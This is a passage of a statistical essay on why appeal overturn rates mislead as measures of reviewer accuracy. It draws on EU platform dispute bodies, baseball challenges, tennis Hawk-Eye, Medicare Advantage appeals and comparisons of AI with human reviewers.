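Appeals Centre Europe cannot judge a deleted post unless the platform supplies it. If the content does not arrive within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. The Centre's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* gives an overturn rate of 77% for its first 1,565 decisions, but 52% of those decisions were defaults. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 48%, overturning the platform in 25% of all decisions and upholding it in 23%. Its overturn rate for the cases it reviewed was therefore 25/48, or about 52%.

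The second report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), covers a period that partly overlaps with the first. It lists 1,193 decisions upheld, 1,714 overturned after review and 7,378 defaults. The table shows the overturn rates with and without defaults, and breaks down the first report's rates by platform, except for YouTube, which had only 29 decisions.

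| | Decisions | Share that were defaults | Overturn rate with defaults | Overturn rate without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, all platforms | 1,565 | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| Facebook | 1,042 | 45% | 76% | 56% |
| Instagram | 253 | 77% | 87% | 43% |
| TikTok | 241 | 57% | 69% | 28% |
| Second report, all platforms | 10,285 | 72% | 88% | 59% |

Instagram looks worse than Facebook when default decisions are counted and better when they are excluded, although the comparison without defaults rests on fewer than 60 reviewed Instagram cases. Defaults make a bigger difference in disputes over suspended accounts. Users won more than 90% of these disputes in the first report, mostly by default. In the second report, the Centre obtained the content in fewer than 150 cases and overturned the decision in 35% of them.

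Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, shows a similar gap. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that it found against the platform in 84.4% of concluded proceedings but 72.1% of those it reviewed on the substance. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

Dropping the defaults removes rulings that contain no information about the post, but the platforms helped to choose the remaining sample. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, says in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025) that platforms sometimes cannot find the content and sometimes refuse to share it, for instance because they think the case falls outside the Centre's remit. Cases that are missing because of a poor search tool may resemble the rest. But a platform that picked what to send could hold back the cases it expected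 to lose, and the 59% would then be too low. Without any assumption about the defaults, the share of decisions in the second report that the Centre would have overturned on review could be anywhere from 17% to 88%.

A change in the mix of disputes can also change the overturn rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the rate for reviewed cases rose from 59% to 74% for October 2025 to September 2026. From April 2026, fraud and scams were the largest group of eligible disputes. In its first 45 rulings on suspected scams that platforms had left up, the Centre had overturned 80% of the platforms' decisions. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that platforms' decisions got worse.

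Some reversals happen because conceding costs less than defending the decision. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that platforms currently bear the cost of out-of-court disputes whether they win or lose. Suppose an insurer would have to spend $60 to defend its refusal of a $40 claim. If it can't recover the $60 by winning, it saves $20 by paying the claim, even if it is certain that the refusal was right.

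At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decision at the start of the process in 35.8% of completed cases. Many of these early reversals may be honest corrections, but the rate was above 50% at one platform and around 2% at another, and that difference could easily reflect the companies' policies on conceding as well as their accuracy. Appeals Centre Europe now lets users give the platform a chance to reverse its decision at first contact. An evaluator should count such concessions separately and compare them with the amount at stake. If concessions are much more common when that amount is just below the cost of a dispute than when it is just above, many of them are probably goodwill.

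### Checkers who make mistakes

Even a full review on the same evidence and under the same rules is an imperfect reference standard, because the checker is sometimes wrong. Suppose the checker gets 10% of cases wrong, whether the original decision was right or wrong, and let w be the share of contested decisions that really are wrong. The checker reverses 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so

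observed overturn rate = 0.9 × w + 0.1 × (1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8 × w

| Contested decisions that are really wrong | Observed overturn rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 62.5% (the human in the example) | 60% |
| 95% | 86% |

The checker's mistakes pull the overturn rate towards 50%. The effect is small in the running example, where the human's rate falls by 2.5 points and the AI's by less, but large when most contests are unfounded. A perfect reviewer, for example, would still have 10% of its contested decisions overturned, and an evaluator who trusted the minimum would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had made mistakes.

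An evaluator who knows the checker's error rate can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true rate. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, this means subtracting 0.1 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.8. When the observed rate is low, a small change in the checker's error rate changes the estimate a lot. An observed rate of 14% gives an estimate of 5% if the checker is wrong 10% of the time, but about 2.6% if it is wrong 12% of the time.

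If checkers are more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, the share of right decisions they reverse cannot be higher than the overturn rate. Under that assumption, Anthropic's 3.3% overturn rate means that its checkers reversed at most about 3.3% of the correct bans they reviewed, but it does not limit how many wrong bans they upheld.

Accuracy is harder to measure when different cases receive different checks, a problem medical researchers call differential verification. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which the patient tries to straighten the arm. The researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and to telephone those who tested negative 7 to 10 days later, recalling them for an X-ray only if they met set criteria. The original analysis treated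 the two checks as equivalent. However, 181 patients who tested negative were X-rayed anyway, so de Groot and colleagues could estimate the test's accuracy against X-rays alone. Assuming that chance determined which of the patients who tested negative were X-rayed, they estimated that the share of negative results that were correct was lower than the original study had reported, and below the 97% needed to rule out fractures safely.

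An evaluator makes a similar mistake by accepting the appeal body's verdict on contested decisions and counting all the others as correct because nobody complained. The absence of a complaint is an even weaker check than a telephone call. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the direction of the bias can vary, so the evaluator cannot assume the result is conservative. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. The Appeals Centre's decisions need at least three categories: cases where the platform supplied the content, defaults, and cases where the platform sent nothing but the Centre reviewed the post through the user's link because it was still online.

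### Testing the labels

The most direct test is blind re-review. The evaluator draws a random sample of contested decisions, including ones that the appeal body upheld, since a checker who defers to the first verdict will uphold some wrong decisions. New checkers then judge them without knowing the first verdict, its reasons, the result of the appeal, or whether a human or an AI made the first decision.

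An evaluator can prepare two versions of each file, one with the evidence the reviewer had and one with everything the appeal body had, and give them to different checkers. If both checkers reject the reviewer's verdict, the reviewer probably made a mistake. If only the checker with the fuller file rejects it, new evidence probably explains the reversal. If neither checker rejects it, the reversal probably came from a default, a concession, a different rule or a mistake on appeal.

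One checker per file is rarely enough. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening children for rheumatic heart disease, at least two members of a blinded panel of seven experts read each confirmatory heart scan, and a third settled any disagreement. Suppose each reader is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The first two are both wrong in 1% of cases and disagree in 18%, and the third gets 10% of those disagreements wrong. The final verdict is therefore wrong in 1% + 1.8% = 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a single reader.

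Having two checkers judge each case lets the evaluator estimate how often they err without knowing the right answers. If there are two possible verdicts and the checkers err independently and at the same rate, disagreement on 18% of cases implies an error rate of 10%. Real checkers share training and find the same cases hard, so they will sometimes make the same mistake. Their error rate is then higher than their disagreements suggest, and a third reader helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

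Re-review covers only a sample, so the appeal body should also record the cause of every reversal at the time. Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher whom Connole quotes, proposes requiring an explanation for each reversed insurance denial. The British legal charity JUSTICE argues in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that if officials can collect reasons for one benefit, they should be able to collect them for the others. A useful set of cause codes would distinguish a different conclusion on the same facts from new evidence, a different rule, a default and a concession. Reversals often have more than one cause, so the form should allow several codes and mark the decisive one.

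Some decisions may have no correct answer. Two careful people can read the same hate-speech policy and disagree about a post, and platforms often reject the Appeals Centre's rulings. By August 2025, Meta had implemented about half of the rulings against it that it had responded to, and TikTok 10 out of 20. In such cases, evaluators should report "disagreement with the appeal body" instead of an error rate. The Centre often uses similar wording, saying it "disagreed with the platform's decision" in 59% of the cases it reviewed.

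A disagreement rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rate at which checkers disagree with one another. If two blinded checkers differ on 18% of a set of posts, a reviewer who differs from each of them on about 18% of the same posts agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other.

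## Measuring the bias where uncontested decisions were checked too

For most appeals records, nobody knows how the uncontested decisions would have fared under the same check. But in baseball and American health insurance, somebody has checked either every decision or a random sample, so an evaluator can calculate the selectivity ratio instead of assuming one. Professional tennis also has records of the same kind of decision from before and after players could contest it.

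### Baseball, where cameras track every pitch

When a batter lets a pitch pass, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it went through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Major League Baseball has let players challenge these calls since the start of the 2026 season. Under the rules described in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher involved may challenge, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which tracks the ball with cameras, makes a binding ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

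Here the reviewer is human and the checker is a machine, but the arithmetic is the same as for an AI reviewer with human checkers. Batters challenge called strikes, and catchers and pitchers challenge called balls, so every wrong call hurts someone who can contest it if the team has a challenge left. By contrast, when an insurer wrongly pays a claim, the error hurts no one who is entitled to contest it.

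Because the cameras also track pitches that nobody challenges, researchers can work out which of those calls were wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) compares each pitch's location with the batter's own strike zone. A called strike was wrong if the ball missed the zone entirely, and a called ball was wrong if any part of the ball touched it. UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires, uses a similar method. Its *Accuracy and Expected Stats* reports that the method agreed with ABS on more than 99.5% of about 1,600 challenged pitches from spring training. Challenged pitches are probably a harder test than pitches in general, because players tend to challenge close calls, where a small tracking error is most likely to change the verdict.

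Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and ABS overturned 5,686 of the calls, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Umpires were wrong far less often than that 54% overturn rate might suggest. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts their accuracy at 92.83% in 2025, the last season without challenges, which came to 10.9 mistakes a game. These two figures imply about 152 calls a game. If umpires were equally accurate in 2026, an average game looked like this:

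| | Wrong calls | Right calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per game | 10.9 | 141 |
| Challenged | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Chance of a challenge | 21% (a1) | 1.4% (a0) |

Dividing 21% by 1.4% gives a selectivity ratio of about 15, which happens to match the human reviewer in the running example. Challenges corrected about a fifth of the mistakes. The overturn rate was 7.5 times the error rate, while reversals per decision, at 1.5%, were about a fifth of the error rate. Someone with only the challenge record could have narrowed the error rate no further than between 1.5% and 54%, assuming that players were at least as likely to challenge wrong calls as right ones.

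The weak point in this calculation is the accuracy figure, which comes from the year before. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) reports that a league executive put umpires' accuracy early in the 2026 season at 93.5%, up from 92.7% over the same number of games in 2025. That comparison covers only about two weeks of play.

*ABS Metrics Documentation*, published on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, defines which pitches are open to challenge and which are "reasonable" to challenge. About 50% of all pitches are in the first group and about 5% are in the second. The "reasonable" group includes every wrong call open to challenge, as well as some close calls that were right. So at most about 10% of the calls open to challenge in 2026 could have been wrong.

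| Assumed error rate | Basis | Selectivity ratio | Share of mistakes that challenges corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | League figure, first two weeks of 2026 | 16.8 | 24% |
| 7.2% | FanGraphs, 2025 season | 15.1 | 21% |
| 10% | Ceiling from Baseball Savant's definitions | 10.5 | 15% |

The ratio is therefore probably between 10 and 17. Much of the remaining doubt is about what counts as a strike. Before 2026, UmpScorecards measured the pitch at the front of home plate and marked a call wrong only if it was more than 90% likely to be wrong. ABS measures at the middle of the plate and seems to allow no margin. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* estimates that removing the margin adds about 1.5 mistakes per 100 calls and that the new zone adds roughly another 0.5. An umpire with a 6% error rate under the old method would have a rate of about 8% under the new one for the same calls.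 With the same challenge record, the estimated selectivity ratio would fall from about 18 to 13. An evaluator comparing contested and uncontested decisions should grade both by the standard that the checking body applies.

### What moves the overturn rate when the umpiring stays the same

Catchers won 59% of their challenges in 2026, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The gap between catchers and pitchers is especially informative because both can challenge the same called balls, so the error rate behind their challenges is the same and only the selection differs. The catchers' odds of success were 59 to 41 and the pitchers' were 40 to 60, so the catchers' selectivity ratio was about 2.2 times the pitchers'. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* attributes the gap to the catcher having the best view, while the pitcher is at least 50 feet from the plate and often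 still moving. The pitchers' figure is rough because they rarely challenge.

Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) breaks down the season's first 4,452 challenges, up to mid-June, 53.3% of which overturned the umpire's call. Among teams that still had both challenges, the rate was 60.2% in the first inning and 36.3% in the ninth, usually the last. A failed challenge in the first inning can leave a team without one at an important moment later, but an unused challenge is of little use once the game is nearly over, so players can challenge on weaker evidence late in the game. For better umpiring alone to explain the drop, the umpires' error rate would have to fall from about 7% in the first inning to under 3% in the ninth.

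The stakes matter too. Baseball Savant calculates how confident a player should be before challenging, treating a lost challenge as a cost of 0.2 runs. If a successful challenge is worth r runs and the player puts the chance of success at q, the challenge breaks even when

q × r = (1 − q) × 0.2, or q = 0.2 / (0.2 + r)

A call worth 0.3 runs justifies a challenge at 40% confidence, while a call worth 0.05 runs requires 80%. Batters' results fit this pattern. They won only 36.6% of their challenges with three balls and two strikes, when the call decides whether the batter reaches first base or is out, compared with 62.3% with one ball and no strikes.

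People still use overturn rates to judge individual umpires. CBS Sports praised David Rackley because players had won only 5 of their 19 challenges against him, or 26%. But if an umpire's true overturn rate is the league's 54%, players still have about a 1.4% chance of winning 5 or fewer of 19. With more than 70 umpires, chance alone would produce about one record like Rackley's if each umpire faced 19 challenges at that rate. He may well be an excellent umpire, but the evidence for that would have to come from his other calls.

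Even a complete record can rank reviewers wrongly if they judge different cases. FanGraphs found that in 2025 minor-league umpires were right on 93.1% of calls and major-league umpires on 92.8%, although challenges had already corrected some of the minor-league mistakes. Yet the major-league umpires were more accurate both on pitches near the edge of the strike zone (82.2% against 81.6%) and on all other pitches (99.73% against 99.71%). Their overall figure was lower because major-league pitchers throw more pitches near the edge, which are harder to call.

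### Tennis, where the right to challenge changed the mistakes

Using the 2025 accuracy figure for 2026 assumes that umpires call pitches the same way when players can challenge them. Evidence from tennis gives a reason to doubt this. In 2006, top tournaments began letting players challenge calls on whether a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, checked the challenged calls. Television broadcasts had already been using Hawk-Eye before then, so it had recorded where balls landed both before and after the change.

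Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used these recordings in *Human Responses to AI Oversight* to compare umpires' calls in men's singles before and after the change. Hawk-Eye's verdict is available for each ball whether or not a player challenged the call, so the comparison does not depend on who challenged. According to the paper, there was no substantial change in the pool of umpires, their training or how tournaments assessed them.

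For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, which implies a fall from roughly 14% to 13%. But for balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, it rose by 8.5 points, or 34%, which implies an increase from about 25% to 33.5%. The umpires had become more willing to call close balls in, so they wrongly called fewer balls out and more balls in.

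Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a successful challenge. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and the players can't resume the point from where it was. The umpire must either order a replay or award the point to the challenger, often in front of angry players and spectators. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, using a model in which umpires weigh the effort of paying attention against the consequences of being wrong.

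A before-and-after comparison can pick up unrelated changes, but a general improvement in umpiring would not explain why mistakes increased on balls that were just out. Television viewers could see Hawk-Eye's verdicts in both periods, so public exposure of mistakes was not new. It is unknown whether umpires would have reacted the same way to a human checker.

The same kind of shift could mislead anyone who judges a reviewer by appeals. In the running example, the human reviewer wrongly refuses 500 cases and wrongly approves 500, and people contest 60% of the wrongful refusals but none of the approvals. Suppose the reviewer starts to worry about being overruled and refuses less often, which removes 100 wrongful refusals but adds 150 wrongful approvals. Reversals fall from 300 to 240, even though total mistakes rise from 1,000 to 1,050.

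Developers could cause the same drift in an AI reviewer by retraining it on decisions that people successfully appealed. An error rate measured before an organisation introduces appeals, or before it retrains the reviewer on their results, may therefore not apply afterwards.

### Medicare Advantage, where inspectors drew a random sample

Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Patients and their doctors can appeal a denial, and the insurer reconsiders it first. In 2019, according to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and about three-quarters of those appeals succeeded at least in part. About 5.6% of all denials were therefore reversed at least in part.

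The health department's inspector general took a random sample of denials from June of the same year. Of the 247 that its reviewers examined, 13% were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. For denials from the same year, then, there are three figures:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Overturn rate | about 75% |
| Denials that the inspectors found met coverage rules | 13% |
| Reversals per denial | 5.6% |

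The sample figure lies between the other two, as the theory predicts when people contest wrong decisions more readily than right ones. If 13% of denials were wrong, patients and doctors appealed about 43% of the wrong denials and 2.2% of the right ones, so the selectivity ratio is about 20. With a sample of 247, the error rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 17%, and the ratio from 15 to 30, from sampling error alone.

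The larger uncertainty is that the inspectors and the insurers may not have been judging the same thing. The inspectors asked whether the request met Medicare's rules, whereas an insurer may reverse a denial because a doctor has sent a missing document. If a third of the successful appeals were won on new evidence, and those denials were right given the original file, then only half of the appealed denials were wrong by the inspectors' standard, and the ratio drops from 20 to about 7. The inspectors' sample also covered only one month and some of the largest insurers, while KFF's figures cover the whole programme for a year. The ratio of 20 is therefore much less certain than the one for baseball, where the same tracking system can grade every call.

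More recent appeal figures are higher. KFF's data for 2024 show that about 11.5% of denials were appealed and about 81% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The inspector general's later report, on requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024, found even higher rates.

| Denials | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Reversals per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation, 2019 | 7.5% | about 75% | 5.6% |
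| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Insurers' decisions did not necessarily get worse between 2019 and 2024. The 9.3% is still below the 13% that the inspectors found in 2019, so the error rate could have stayed the same if patients and doctors went from successfully appealing 43% of the wrong denials to about 72%. More people may have learned that appeals tend to succeed.

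The nursing figure of 17% is harder to explain that way. Unless about a quarter or more of the reversals had some cause other than a mistake, the error rate among nursing denials in June 2024 was above the 13% found for denials in general five years earlier. The insurers' trade group says new information explains many reversals, so it would take a new random sample to find out whether the error rate was higher.

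### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The best-known claim about an AI reviewer's accuracy in this field comes from a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken, whose nursing care UnitedHealth had stopped covering, and another family filed a proposed class action against the company in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that UnitedHealth used the algorithm to override doctors' judgements and knew it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

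The 90% comes from the claim that more than nine in ten denials were reversed when patients appealed, which makes it an overturn rate, not an error rate. Under the odds formula, an overturn rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by the selectivity ratio gives the odds that a denial was wrong:

| Selectivity ratio | Implied error rate among denials |
|---|---|
| 1 (appealed denials are a fair sample) | 90% |
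| 7 (Medicare Advantage, if new evidence explains a third of reversals) | 56% |
| 15 (baseball) | 38% |
| 20 (Medicare Advantage, taking every reversal as a mistake) | 31% |

The last three rows use ratios from other settings, so they are illustrations, not estimates for nH Predict. An insurer would be seriously at fault if even 31% of its denials were wrong. But the range is wide, and the 90% figure does not help narrow it.

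The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 90% of those appeals succeed, reversals would amount to just 0.18% of all denials, which is very little evidence about the rest. The 0.2% looks far too low for nursing care, where the inspector general found appeals against 18% of refusals. If patients had appealed 18% of the denials in the lawsuit and won 90% of those appeals, about 16% of all denials would have been reversed. That would support the plaintiffs' case much more strongly, provided that most of the reversals corrected real mistakes.

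Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be an error rate for the algorithm, because it would leave out cases in which nH Predict's estimate led to an approval and include denials that employees would have issued without the tool. A 90% overturn rate also does not show that the algorithm does worse than people. The 19 organisations in the inspector general's report together reversed 95% of appealed nursing refusals, whatever mixture of staff and software had produced them.

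If the figure is accurate, it supports a narrower criticism. UnitedHealth abandoned most of the denials that patients challenged, and a company that repeatedly does this has good reason to examine the denials that nobody challenged.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both concern whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide how accurate nH Predict is. To measure its accuracy, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of its cases, including approvals and denials that nobody appealed. The files they would need belong to UnitedHealth.

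## Comparing AI with human reviewers from contested decisions

Even a trustworthy error rate for nH Predict would not show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than the staff who would otherwise decide. As explained earlier, overturn rates rank two reviewers correctly if their selectivity ratios are equal. When the ratios differ, the distortion in the comparison depends only on how many times larger one ratio is than the other.

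### When the bias cancels

For any reviewer, the overturn odds equal the error odds times the selectivity ratio. Dividing the AI's version of that formula by the human's gives

ratio of overturn odds = ratio of error odds × ratio of selectivity ratios

In the running example, the AI's overturn odds are 180 to 176, or 1.02, and the human's are 300 to 180, or 1.67. The AI's overturn odds are 0.61 times the human's, even though its true error odds are 1.23 times the human's. The AI looks much better because its selectivity ratio is half the human's, and 1.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61.

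Reversals per decision equal e × a1, so the same division gives

ratio of reversals per decision = ratio of error rates × ratio of a1s

In this example, the AI's true error rate is 1.2 times the human's, but people contest its mistakes half as often, so its rate of contested mistakes is only 0.6 times the human's (1.2 × 0.5). Comparing rates of contested mistakes requires only that a1, the share of mistakes people contest, be the same for both reviewers. Comparing overturn rates allows a1 to differ, provided that a0, the share of correct decisions people contest, differs in the same proportion.

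The table keeps the true error rates at 10% for the human and 12% for the AI, and changes only how people contest the AI's decisions.

| How often people contest the AI's decisions, compared with the human's | AI's overturn rate (human's: 62.5%) | AI's reversals per decision (human's: 3.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 67.2% | 3.6% |
| Half as often, right or wrong | 67.2% | 1.8% |
| Half as often when the AI is right | 80.4% | 3.6% |
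| Half as often when the AI is wrong (the running example) | 50.6% | 1.8% |

If people are half as likely to contest an AI decision as a human one, whether or not the decision is right, the overturn rate still ranks the reviewers correctly, but reversals per decision may not. When the two measures rank the reviewers differently, and the same checkers treat both reviewers alike, people must be contesting the reviewers' decisions at different rates.

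We can estimate a0 fairly closely from the record. Dividing the number of contested decisions that the checker upheld by the number of all decisions gives (1 − e) × a0, which is only a little below a0 if most decisions are right. This is 1.80% for the human and 1.76% for the AI. As long as neither reviewer is wrong more than 20% of the time, a0 is between about 1.8% and 2.3% for both, so the ranking depends almost entirely on a1. On these figures, the AI is actually the worse reviewer if people contest its mistakes less than 60% as often as the human's. This threshold helps in judging whether a given reason for contesting AI decisions differently could change the ranking.

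### Trust, and whether people know a machine decided

The most direct evidence comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 5,000 people in the United States to consider two decisions, one rejecting a job applicant and one denying unemployment benefits. The benefits decision was more clearly a mistake. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to read that either an algorithm or a person had made the decision.

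| | AI decided | Human decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Job rejection** | | |
| Saw the decision as unfair | 65% | 23% |
| Of those, likely to complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% |
| Both, as a share of everyone | 32% | 11% |
| **Benefits denial** | | |
| Saw the decision as unfair | 70% | 42% |
| Of those, likely to complain or appeal | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Both, as a share of everyone | 61% | 33% |

Treyger and colleagues conclude that people are at most slightly more willing to take action against an algorithm than against a human. The difference was 7.4 points for the benefits denial, which was statistically significant, and 2.5 points for the job rejection, which was not. But these comparisons include only people who thought the decision unfair, and far more people thought so when an algorithm had made it. Assuming that no one else would have contested the decision, people were about 1.8 times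 as likely to contest the benefits denial when it came from an AI, and 2.9 times as likely to contest the job rejection.

If the benefits denial stands in for a wrong decision and the job rejection for a right one, these ratios would raise the AI's a1 to about 55% and its a0 to about 5.9% in the running example. That assumption is a stretch, because the job scenario had no clear right answer. The AI's reversals per decision would then be 6.6%, more than twice the human's, while its overturn rate would be 56%, below the human's 62.5%. Distrust of machines could therefore bias the two figures in opposite directions, because it makes people contest more of the AI's mistakes but adds even more unfounded complaints.

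These are stated intentions, and people appeal much less often than they say they would. About 80% or more of the respondents who saw the benefits denial as unfair said they were likely to complain or appeal, but patients and providers appealed only 18% of nursing refusals in Medicare Advantage. If the gap between intention and action is wider for AI decisions than for human ones, the ratios above would not hold for real appeals.

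Research on general attitudes to AI decisions has produced mixed findings. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports that people choose algorithms far more often than academic and media commentary suggests. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which an AI or a human redistributed earnings between two players. People preferred the AI as decision-maker but were happier with what humans decided. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* found no general tendency to accept either AI or human judgements more readily, and acceptance depended on what each had judged. Even a firm preference for AI would not imply fewer appeals, because choosing who will decide is different from objecting to a decision that has gone against you.

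Who hears the appeal may matter as much as who made the decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) sets out to test whether applicants value an appeal more when a human is already involved in the decision. The theory is that a complaint achieves more when someone with authority can act on it. The paper also considers the opposite possibility, that an appeal to a human becomes more valuable when an AI decides alone. In the rule from the earlier section on why people contest, both ideas concern q, the challenger's estimate of the chance of a reversal.

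Attitudes to machines can affect whether people contest a decision only if they know, or suspect, that a machine made it. European law requires platforms to disclose any use of automation in the statement of reasons for each moderation decision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million of these statements, filed by eight platforms in a public database for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made practically all of those decisions on the day the user created the content. If the notices that users receive carry the same labels, many people do not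 know that a machine decided, and the gap in the RAND survey would be smaller in practice.

### Explanations and the cost of appealing

An accurate explanation should raise the selectivity ratio, but a fluent but mistaken one could lower it by persuading someone with a good case to give up. Both effects differ between AI and human reviewers if the AI writes its own reasons and human staff choose theirs from a list. In the RAND survey, 60% of people who read about a benefits denial by an algorithm agreed that the process lacked transparency, compared with 46% of those who read about one by a human.

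The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wants platforms to tell people why their content was removed and whether a human or a machine decided. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board also argues that people who appeal should be able to add context that the reviewer may have misread, such as satire or condemnation. This would help users but also increase reversals based on new evidence. A platform that let people add context only when appealing automated removals would make the AI look worse compared with human reviewers.

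Obstacles to appealing have a similar effect. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West in which 230 social media users had appealed a removal and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how to, and others expected no reply. The survey probably over-represents people willing to appeal, since almost half of respondents had done so, compared with roughly one complaint for every ten removals on Facebook. It still shows why a1 can be low even among people who feel wronged. People who assume that nobody reads complaints about automated decisions have less reason to file one.

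Platforms can also punish unfounded complaints. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, while deciding 7 million complaints. The risk of suspension should deter people with weak cases more than people with strong ones, which would raise the overturn rate. But YouTube's overturn rate was only 9.6%, compared with TikTok's 46.2%, so YouTube may be responding to many weak complaints that the penalties have not stopped.

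An evaluator comparing two reviewers can ignore all of these burdens if the organisation uses the same notice, form and penalties for both reviewers' decisions. Differences in these burdens are the easiest cause of unequal contest rates to remove, although people may still react differently to the same notice if it names a machine.

### Different cases and different kinds of mistake

Organisations often give the easy cases to the AI. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it will need less human review in areas that are easy to automate and will focus human expertise on "the most sensitive and difficult areas". When organisations do this, the human reviewers' error rates reflect the difficulty of their cases as well as their skill.

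Suppose the AI in the running example received 8,000 easy cases and 2,000 hard ones, and the human received 4,000 easy cases and 6,000 hard ones.

| | Easy cases: wrong decisions | Hard cases: wrong decisions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 840 of 6,000 (14%) | 10% |
| AI | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 12% |
| AI, if it had the human's cases | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 16% |

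The reviewers' true error rates of 10% and 12% look close, but the AI would be wrong on 16% of the human's cases. As with the major-league and minor-league umpires, even a complete record would not remove this problem, so the evaluator has to compare the reviewers within each type of case or run both on the same cases.

Routing also changes who can complain. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of removals, automated removals, complaints and restored posts for each policy area in the European Union in the first half of 2025. The rates below are calculated from those counts, although some complaints concern removals made before that period.

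| Policy area | Share of removals that were automated | Complaints per 100 removals | Overturn rate | Reversals per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 17.6 | 16% | 2.8% |

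Automated systems made nearly all of the spam removals, and people made most of the bullying removals. Spam has the higher overturn rate, but bullying has four times as many reversals per removal. Bullying removals must therefore be contested more often, unless the checkers treat the two areas differently. This is probably because many spammers run accounts in bulk and have little interest in arguing over one post, while people accused of bullying often feel insulted. A critic of automation could cite the overturn rates in the first three rows, and a defender could cite the reversals per removal for spam, but neither comparison separates the automated systems' performance from the kind of post they handled.

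AI mistakes are also more likely to come in batches. One faulty rule or model update can produce the same wrong decision thousands of times in a day, whereas human reviewers' mistakes tend to be more scattered. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals very briefly in late 2025. A batch may raise a1, since people affected by the same mistake at the same time can discuss it with each other and attract press coverage. But the organisation may find the fault after a few complaints and restore every affected post, including those whose owners never complained. Its recorded reversals then depend on how it counts those posts.

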